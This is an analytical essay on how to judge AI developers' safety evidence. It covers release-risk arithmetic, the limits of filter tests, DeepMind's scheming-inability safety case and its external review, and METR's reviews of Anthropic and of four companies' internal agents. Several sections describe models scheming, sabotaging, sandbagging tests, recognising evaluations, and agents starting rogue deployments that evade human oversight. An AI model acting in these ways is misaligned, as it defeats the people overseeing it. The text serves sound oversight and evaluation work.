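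Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think experts have exaggerated that barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and warn that assessments relying on the barrier create a false sense of security. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to require skill learned from a teacher. But few people in either group completed the later tasks.

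The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR does not think money is the main obstacle, since good biology benchmarks cost similar amounts. Time is scarcer, because a developer typically has between a few days and a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory.

METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards. This works only when a release is reversible. A company can change the filters on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model whose files anybody can download. It therefore seems reasonable to demand much stronger evidence before a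 developer publishes the files of a very capable model.

### A rule for deciding when to release

How much evidence to demand should depend on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a model causes serious harm, G the gain from releasing it if it is safe, and L the loss if it is not. Holding the model back brings neither gain nor loss. The average result of a release is then (1 − p)G − pL, which is above zero when

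p < G / (G + L)

If the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, release makes sense only when the probability of harm is below 1%.

That is the calculation for somebody who counts everyone's losses. A developer looking only at its own accounts would make two changes. It bears only a share of the loss, s, because most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people. It also loses an amount D by waiting, because rivals take its customers. It therefore compares (1 − p)G − psL, its average result from a release, with −D, its result from waiting. Release now looks worthwhile when

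p < (G + D) / (G + sL)

| Developer's situation (G = 1, L = 99) | D | s | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bears the whole loss and waiting costs nothing | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| Rivals gain from its delay | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Other people bear 90% of the loss | 0 | 0.1 | About 9% |
| Both | 1 | 0.1 | About 18% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured G, L, D or s for a real release. In this example, competition doubles the cut-off, the uneven sharing of losses multiplies it by about nine, and the two effects multiply together. With s at 0.1, a developer that stood to lose 9.9 by waiting would have a cut-off of 100%. If it stood to lose more, it would be better off releasing even a model that was certain to cause harm.

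The calculation is unfair to developers in one respect, because it counts the whole gain as theirs when customers also benefit. If a developer received only a tenth of the gain, bore a tenth of the loss and lost nothing by waiting, its cut-off would return to 1%. The problem arises when a developer's share of the gain is larger than its share of the loss.

A company cannot lose more than it has, so it would bear only a small share of the losses from the worst disasters. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Anthropic raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. If an accident with one of its models did that much damage and wiped out the company's entire value, its owners would bear about 6% of the cost.

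Several of these terms can change. Liability for damage raises s, though only up to what the company can pay, and compulsory insurance could raise it further. California's maximum fine of $1 million barely raises s. A good reputation also raises it, since a trusted company has more to lose from an accident. A rule that makes every developer wait equally long would reduce D, because no rival could profit from the delay. An order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market penalizes the developer for a release that the government considers unsafe, even if the model never harms anyone.

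A real decision also has more than two options. A developer can release a model to a few customers first, or add safeguards that lower p, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. Waiting may have drawbacks, but it may also produce evidence, and the formula leaves out this reason to wait. The formula is also a poor guide where the loss is human extinction, since any finite figure for L would be arbitrary.

The hardest term to estimate is p, even with good test results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold increase in novices' success with AI, if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found one, with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The size of a laboratory effect therefore can't be taken as the increase in risk outside the laboratory, and estimating p would also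 require knowing how likely such an outbreak was to begin with.

### What a run of clean tests can establish

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three ways to show that a model's abilities pose little risk. The easiest is to compare the model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. This works well if the new model is weaker. It can also work if the two are equally capable and the developer gives the new model the same safeguards, but it can't show that a model poses little risk if it is more capable than all earlier ones.

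A developer can also look for a bottleneck, a step that attackers cannot manage without help, and test whether the model can help with it. The argument fails if experts have picked the wrong step, and the laboratory trial suggests they might, because many novices in it learned to grow cells by themselves. The third way is to simulate a large part of an attack with and without the model. The laboratory trial came close to this but left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. Simulations rely on fewer assumptions about which step matters, but they are slow.

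Tests of safeguards often produce a count, such as 300 attacks on a filter and no successes. Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a filter fails at a rate f, the chance that it stops all of n independent attacks is (1 − f)^n. A filter that lets through 1% of attacks would therefore have a perfect record in about 5% of 300-attack tests.

After n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, that limit is about 1%, and a single failure would raise it to about 1.6%. To show that a filter fails less than once in a million attacks, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

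A failure rate of 1% is not very reassuring when attempts are easy to repeat. Somebody who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Real attackers also don't make independent attempts. They study each refusal, change their approach and share what works. A filter may hold through thousands of attacks until somebody finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past it on almost any request, and then it may fail nearly every time. The 3/n rule assumes a steady failure rate, which such a filter doesn't have. For this kind of threat, the testers' skill and the hours they spent are more informative than the number of attempts.

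Rare catastrophes may also require circumstances that no tester has set up, such as a project that runs for months or a model that has access to the systems used to train its successor. Three hundred clean trials on ordinary tasks provide very little evidence of how a model would behave in those conditions. More trials of the same kind won't help if the model recognises them as tests.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

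Regulators of other industries that can kill many people at once put a number on the risk they accept. For large passenger aircraft, American and European regulators say in their guidance that a catastrophic failure should happen, on average, less than once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages the core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

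Engineers check the aviation limit by calculation, because checking it by flying would take three billion hours without an accident under the 3/n rule, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. They measure how often each part fails and work out how failures combine. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

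This method doesn't carry over easily to AI. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Developers do stack several safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and account checks. But unlike a pair of hydraulic pumps, these safeguards face an attacker who may find a trick that defeats several at once, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied together.

A numerical limit would still have advantages. It would separate the political question of how much risk to tolerate from the technical one of how much a model poses. It could also be set in advance, which would prevent a developer from looking at its results first and then deciding that they are acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk-management standards place the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. Numbers can also be combined across developers, unlike ratings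 such as "very low". If each of ten developers ran an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1% a year.

The main objection is that nobody can currently estimate these probabilities well, perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. A company under pressure to meet a limit could therefore do so by choosing favourable assumptions, and its estimate would look more scientific than "very low" but be no more reliable.

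Nuclear power's record is a reason for caution about safety estimates. At least five power reactors worldwide have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American benchmark, though the comparison is rough because the reactors varied widely in design and regulation. The nuclear industry can at least use its operating record to correct its estimates. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and they could get one only through terrible harm.

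For now, a strict pass-or-fail risk limit would probably reward optimistic modelling more than safety. A milder version would be closer to how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats its own figures, as goals alongside detailed engineering requirements. A developer could state the yearly chance of catastrophe it considers tolerable, publish its estimate as a range, and give the assumptions behind both ends. If its limit was 1% and it put the risk between 0.1% and 5%, it would have to explain why it released the model anyway.

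## Checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion

A developer can report every test result accurately and still draw a conclusion that the results don't support. Checking for this takes less expertise than running the tests, and a reader can do much of it with the published documents alone.

The safety case Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good one to practise on. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which explained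 its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They chose this stance to offset the tendency of people who write safety cases to look for confirmation, so their review is deliberately one-sided. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Their combined lists already contained many of the problems the team later developed, so several people reading separately can find many problems without a three-month review.

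### The claim, the system and the setting

In the diagram of its argument, DeepMind claims that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had goals its developers did not intend. This is stronger than the paper's abstract, which says "almost certainly incapable", and broader than the argument itself, which covers only harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues understand that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the case is partly a claim about safeguards, and a reader who took it as a claim only about the model's inability would forget to ask for evidence about the oversight.

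DeepMind does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. In another paper, DeepMind describes such harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society, but it still needs to say which harms its argument covers.

Whether the evidence supports the conclusion also depends on what "the model" includes. In use, a model works with software that gives it tools, memory and permissions, alongside monitors and people who can stop it. The reviewers sketched such a system with 11 components and found that DeepMind had tested one of them, the language model. Results for the model alone may carry over to the whole system, but the developer has to argue that they do, because tools and memory can add abilities that the model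 lacks on its own.

DeepMind was just as vague about the setting. It wrote that its case applied to "internal deployment" but didn't say which teams would use the model, for what work, or under whose supervision. The phrase could mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees, and a mistake in Search, Android or Chrome could reach billions of people.

It is also unclear what decision DeepMind meant the case to support. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but Google called its approach to misalignment exploratory in the version of its framework released a few months later. The reviewers applied the standard they thought right for a release decision. If DeepMind meant the case only as research, many of the gaps are unsurprising, and the criticism applies mainly to anyone who would rely on the case for more than that.

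### Ways that harm could come about

It is best to write your own list of dangers before reading the developer's, because reading someone else's list makes it harder to notice what is missing. DeepMind considered three threats: a model might sabotage code, research or decisions. Barrett and colleagues added routes to harm that don't involve scheming. For example, staff might rely on a model so heavily that they no longer understand the work well enough to notice its errors, or an unreliable model might make a serious mistake. Even proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme would not reduce these dangers.

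One safety case need not cover every danger, but the developer should say which ones it leaves out and where it deals with them. Combinations of dangers are easy to miss. Google's framework covered misuse by people and misalignment separately, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had considered a person misusing a misaligned model. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so a careful reader will often think of some that the developer has not listed.

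The list also helps a reader decide how strict to be. The reviewers borrowed a method from the car industry that rates a failure by how bad it would be, how many people it could reach and how easily someone could control it. They thought DeepMind's case needed strong evidence by all three measures. An argument that a chatbot will not embarrass its owner could be accepted on much weaker evidence.

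### Claims, reasons and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and the reasons that connect them, which safety engineers call arguments. If the claim is that the model lacks awareness, and the evidence is that it failed eleven tests of awareness, the argument would have to be that an aware model would have passed at least some of the tests.

Developers and researchers often don't explain why their evidence supports their claims. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had attached test results to several claims without explaining the connection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the same gap in a published template for arguing that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

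DeepMind's case has two main premises. The first is that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of itself and its circumstances that it can act on. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument runs:

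H requires both S and A

the model lacks S, or it lacks A

therefore, no H

The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise. But doubts about the premises add up, so a long argument can be weak even when every premise looks plausible. If a reader is 90% sure of each of two premises, the chance that both are true could be as low as 80%. With ten premises at 95% each, the chance that all are true could be as low as 50%.

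| What DeepMind claims | Its support | The reviewers' main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm would take the stealth of the most skilled humans | A comparison with how companies oversee their staff | Severe harm has got past ordinary oversight before |
| Severe harm would take basic situational awareness | Papers by other researchers | The papers show that awareness matters, not that this much is the minimum |
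| The model lacks that stealth | Five tests | Only two of them give meaningful support |
| The model lacks that awareness | Eleven tests | Nine are versions of one task |

The reviewers also questioned the word "or" in the second premise. They thought a model with only one of the two abilities might still cause severe harm in some settings. If they are right, DeepMind would have to show that its model lacks both abilities.

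### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in an argument, such as a counter-example to a claim or a flaw in a test. The reviewers listed 20, and DeepMind had already named ten in its own paper. The reviewers praised this openness, the clear layout of the argument, the thoughtful tests and the decision to release the tests publicly. They considered the case unusually explicit by industry standards.

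Still, a developer can name a doubt without answering it. DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. The same thing happens in system cards. For each limitation a developer admits, readers can check whether it ran another test, narrowed its conclusion, or gave a reason for accepting the doubt. If it did none of these, the limitation has had no effect on the argument.

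The most serious defeater concerns oversight. DeepMind reasoned that companies' ordinary supervision has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them, so a model under similar supervision would need similar skill. DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" for this claim in its diagram, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with neither. The premise therefore rests on an analogy between models and employees, which holds only if supervision of people has been effective, companies watch their models at least as closely, and models resemble people in the ways that matter. DeepMind itself pointed out that models work much faster than people and that companies may save money by supervising the models less.

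Barrett and colleagues then looked for cases where ordinary supervision had failed. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the people responsible had access to an important system, and their error got past the usual controls without any stealth.

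These examples are good but not perfect. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of what the reviewers count as severe, and both disasters were accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. That second difference probably matters less than it seems, since a check that misses a faulty change is no more reliable when the fault is deliberate. A third case, which the reviewers mention in passing, fits better. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised bets that one of its traders had deliberately hidden. One such case refutes the claim that supervised humans cannot cause severe harm, although DeepMind could still defend the weaker claim that they rarely do.

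### Does each test measure the ability in question?

A model's failure on a test supports the claim that it lacks an ability only to the extent that a model with the ability would have passed. Suppose a reader is undecided, at 50%, and a model without the ability would fail the test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the reader's confidence in the claim to 95%. If a model with the ability would fail half the time, perhaps because the test also requires an unrelated skill, a failure raises that confidence to only about 66%.

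A model could fail several of DeepMind's tests for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. One of the stealth tests required long-term planning, so a stealthy model that planned badly would have failed it. Most of the awareness tests required a model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that was aware of its situation might still fail because it gave up early or used its tools badly.

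Repeating similar tests also makes evidence look stronger than it is. The reviewers estimated that the eleven awareness tests amounted to about three independent ones. Suppose the model's failure on each test favoured DeepMind's claim by 1.5 to 1. Eleven independent failures would together favour it by about 86 to 1, but three would favour it by only about 3.4 to 1.

The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They did not publish numbers because they found the necessary probabilities too subjective. DeepMind itself called its pass marks "somewhat arbitrary" and warned readers to take its human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt".

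### Common weak points in test evidence

A low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to separate problems that users could easily fix, such as a badly worded prompt or a broken tool, from real limits on what a model can do. Erratic results on similar tasks often indicate a fault in the test. Even a thorough tester can miss a danger by examining one model at a time, because somebody might combine a model that generates good ideas with another that is better at carrying them out.

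A benchmark may also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. On such a benchmark, a developer can appear to make progress on safety just by releasing a more capable model. A test that tracks capability is poor evidence that a model is disposed to behave well, though it can be good evidence that the model is unable to do something.

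In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, matched scores on reasoning tests more closely than they matched scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report with a new commercial model, so the reported bias score may actually measure reasoning.

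Scoring rules can mislead in their own way. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and decide which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

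In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 score of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although the program does not distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

They also compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge. A model can do well on AgentHarm either because it refuses harmful tasks or because it tries them and fails, and the main score does not distinguish between the two. The benchmarks were designed to measure different things, so different results are to be expected, but a developer can make almost any model look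 good or bad by choosing which one to report.

Most safety benchmarks are also much simpler than real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed test a single exchange with a model, and only 38% base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic raised a similar concern in a November 2026 paper, that a model may answer the first question safely and then give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context.

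A test can understate a model's safety as well as overstate it. OpenAI researchers compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in roughly similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A reader should therefore ask for evidence that a test score predicts real behaviour even when the score is bad.

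Results may also come from an earlier model, as when Anthropic used trials of Claude Opus 4 to describe Claude Opus 4.6. Some developers test a version from partway through training, then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within limits. The Frontier Model Forum says these methods are not yet reliable. An older result can still be useful if the developer explains why the new model should be no more dangerous, but that explanation needs its own evidence.

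Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report by Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Building the opposite case

After looking for individual flaws, a reader can try to write the best argument that the conclusion does not follow. Separate doubts that seem minor may have the same cause. Barrett and colleagues wrote three such arguments. They grouped the problems with the tests into one and the problems with relying on human oversight into another.

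The last objected that DeepMind had argued only from tests of the product. An airline regulator also asks how the manufacturer controls changes to its designs, whether its staff are competent, and who can stop work when something looks wrong. In DeepMind's case, a reader would want to know whether the company reruns its tests after each update, who checks that the testing software itself works, and what would prevent managers from cutting back on oversight under commercial pressure. DeepMind had listed such cutbacks as a defeater but did not commit to preventing them.

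The reviewers add that systems able to cause severe harm typically have to meet a failure rate of around one in a billion, and that behavioural tests alone cannot establish a rate that low, as the 3/n rule implies. Taken literally, this standard would rule out every current frontier model for any use that could cause severe harm. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field, not DeepMind in particular.

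A successful counter-case doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have been unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Similarly, METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. The reader then has to rely on other evidence, or decide based on who has the burden of proof.

### When the conclusion expires

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. Having a time limit helps, but Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind did not tie it to anything measurable. A successor released after six weeks, well within that period, could be much more capable. The abilities that worried DeepMind are also commercially useful, because an assistant that plans well and understands its circumstances can do more work. DeepMind was therefore trying to develop the same abilities that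 would invalidate its safety case.

A better expiry condition lists the events that would reopen the question, such as an update to the model, a jump in its test scores, new tools or permissions, a wider group of users, or an unexpected incident. Some of these can happen without any action by the developer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders often find better ways to use a model soon after its release, so a correct claim that a model can't do something can become false even if the model hasn't changed. Developers can leave a margin for this or set a date for new tests.

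### Objections to safety cases

Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think so. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence.

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents like this that only confirm what their writers already believe.

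They reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That describes good practice, but it doesn't explain what would keep a company under commercial pressure from slipping into bad practice. Barrett and colleagues offer a more practical answer by recommending that companies bring in people to try to break the argument. They also recommend that the company sign the case instead of named employees, so that critics don't have to attack a colleague's work.

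Other researchers have proposed that a regulator should read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that they were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle the matter for AI, because the counter-cases in the DeepMind review served a similar purpose and proved useful.

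A different objection is that safety cases suit stable machines. An airliner keeps the same wings from year to year, and engineers designed each part for a known purpose. AI developers train models without fully understanding how the models work, and often change them after release. Bowen and colleagues argue that, under a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard, evaluators need to confirm only one compelling safety case, after which testing can stop.

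Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading, because the armed forces keep reassessing their equipment until they retire it. They blame the way AI researchers have adapted the method. Researchers typically write the case shortly before release, using tests of the finished model, whereas engineers in other industries start when they begin designing. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. For AI, such decisions might include what to leave out of the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or whether to adopt a design whose reasoning is harder to read.

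This answers the complaint that safety cases go out of date, since a company can keep revising them. It is less convincing about design. An engineer can calculate how much load a thicker wing will bear, but nobody can yet calculate how much less dangerous a model becomes when its developer removes certain documents from the training data. The developer has to test the finished model to find out, and then faces the usual problems of test evidence. Records from development can still show whether the company considered a danger while the model was easy to change, or only after the release date was set.

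## Independent review: access, payment and independence

Even a careful reader who finds gaps in a published argument cannot discover what the developer left out of it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 staff it surveyed believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disclosed that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR knew this only because Anthropic had said so in private correspondence.

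An outside reviewer needs to see the full, unredacted claim and the evidence for it, such as test logs and survey forms. The reviewer also needs time to ask questions, freedom to publish an unwelcome verdict, and an income that doesn't depend on the verdict. Few reviewers of AI developers have had all of these at once.

### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Anthropic's rules for external review, in version 3.4 of its policy (in force since July 2026), meet some of these needs better than others.

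| What a reviewer needs | What Anthropic promises | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The whole claim | Every section goes to at least one reviewer, with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require | Anthropic may divide the sections, so no single reviewer has to see them all |
| The evidence | Anthropic expects to spend "some time" on follow-up questions | Any right to see test data or logs, or to interview staff |
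| Time | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt | A review before management decides |
| Freedom to publish | No limits except on confidential information | A way to settle disputes about what is confidential |
| Independent income | Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic | A rule on who pays for the review |

Anthropic picks the reviewers in consultation with its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, a power it gained in April 2026. The people who carry out a review, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at Anthropic. The rule on income is looser. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a team that earned 90% of its income from them might still qualify.

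The timing is a bigger weakness. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the board receives it, and reviewers receive it within a week of the board. An outside reviewer who finds a serious flaw is therefore asking managers to reverse a decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this.

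Most reports don't need independent review. It is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The trust can also demand a review of any report, but that review may be private.

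Suppose Anthropic found that a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, then cut most of the evidence from the public report for safety reasons. Anthropic would not have to show the full report to any outsider unless the model had also crossed the threshold for automated research or the trust asked.

The rule also misses awkward details that a developer leaves out of its report, because it covers only redactions. The February report's section on automated research contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to assess, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that Anthropic had only summarised.

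### METR's review of the February report

METR's formal review began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave it an unpublished supplement. The supplement contained Anthropic's internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster research, the survey's questions, and details of Anthropic's follow-up with respondents. A small METR team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May, 63 days after it began.

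METR identified five claims that it considered the main support for Anthropic's case. It agreed with four, including the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It was uncertain about the fifth, Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without automating everything. The dangers Anthropic described could still arise if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

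Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

Anthropic's case relied mainly on the staff survey, in which METR found several faults. The most serious was the range of answers offered. When asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, staff could choose nothing lower than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk that nobody would call very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

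The survey's wording also leaned towards a reassuring result. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling "out or in" ASL-4, the level of protection above ASL-3. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor issue, and it probably is for staff who already had a firm view, but it matters more for anyone who was unsure.

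At first, five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic would not have contacted an employee who had misread the question and answered "unlikely", so the corrections could only make the model look less capable.

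One of the five still gave no direct answer after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a no. It would have been accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and that one did not answer the question.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all clearly said no, by the 3/n rule almost a fifth of the whole staff could still disagree.

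METR doubts that a bigger survey would be enough, because people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR is especially sceptical that people can estimate how much a model they have hardly used might improve with better tools.

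On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the report as it stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements in supporting software. In that version, METR dropped the two corresponding criticisms and changed its rating for the presentation of the evidence from a significant issue to none. The corrections made the summary more accurate but did not strengthen the evidence, so the coarse answers, the framing, the small sample and the gap about partial automation all remained. METR recommends that people read the original.

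Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of either version, as well as a right to redact sensitive information. It used neither right, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed a veto. Still, if a developer can suppress reviews, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, and Anthropic now promises this in its policy for reviews under its formal process.

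### Why a true conclusion can still fail

METR thinks the conclusion is right, but said it would probably have disagreed with it on Anthropic's evidence alone. Readers may ask what harm a weak survey did if the model was safe.

The chance of harm from an unreliable method grows each time a developer reuses it. Suppose nine in ten new models are harmless, and a developer approves every model without testing any. Each approval has a 90% chance of being right, but over ten releases the chance of approving at least one dangerous model is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A reviewer who accepts a safety claim because it turned out to be true has learned something about that model, but hardly anything about whether the developer would have noticed a dangerous one.

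Anthropic's survey was better than no test, but its reported result would have been the same whether staff thought the model had a 40% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher or no chance.

Rejecting the claim doesn't require withdrawing the model. By May, METR's own tests gave a good reason to leave Claude Opus 4.6 on sale. The sensible response was to base the claim on that better evidence and fix the survey before relying on it for a more capable model.

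### One assessment of four companies

METR's other large project that spring assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the companies' internal use of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

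All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before answering. They also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so its summary describes what all four provided and doesn't rank them by openness.

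METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Companies could remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it thought it was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stated that nothing important to those conclusions was missing, apart from what it noted in the text.

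METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one robust enough to survive serious efforts to stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

Any company could also have left the pilot silently before it approved the release of its information. If a fifth developer had joined, seen a damaging draft and withdrawn, the public report would still list the same four names. METR also says that it depends on good working relationships with developers, and that this influenced its judgment. It contested relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

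METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for describing these pressures, since hardly anyone could have discovered them otherwise. All of these pressures would have made the report milder, so its unfavourable findings are easier to trust than the absence of criticism on other points.

### The August report and a disputed threshold

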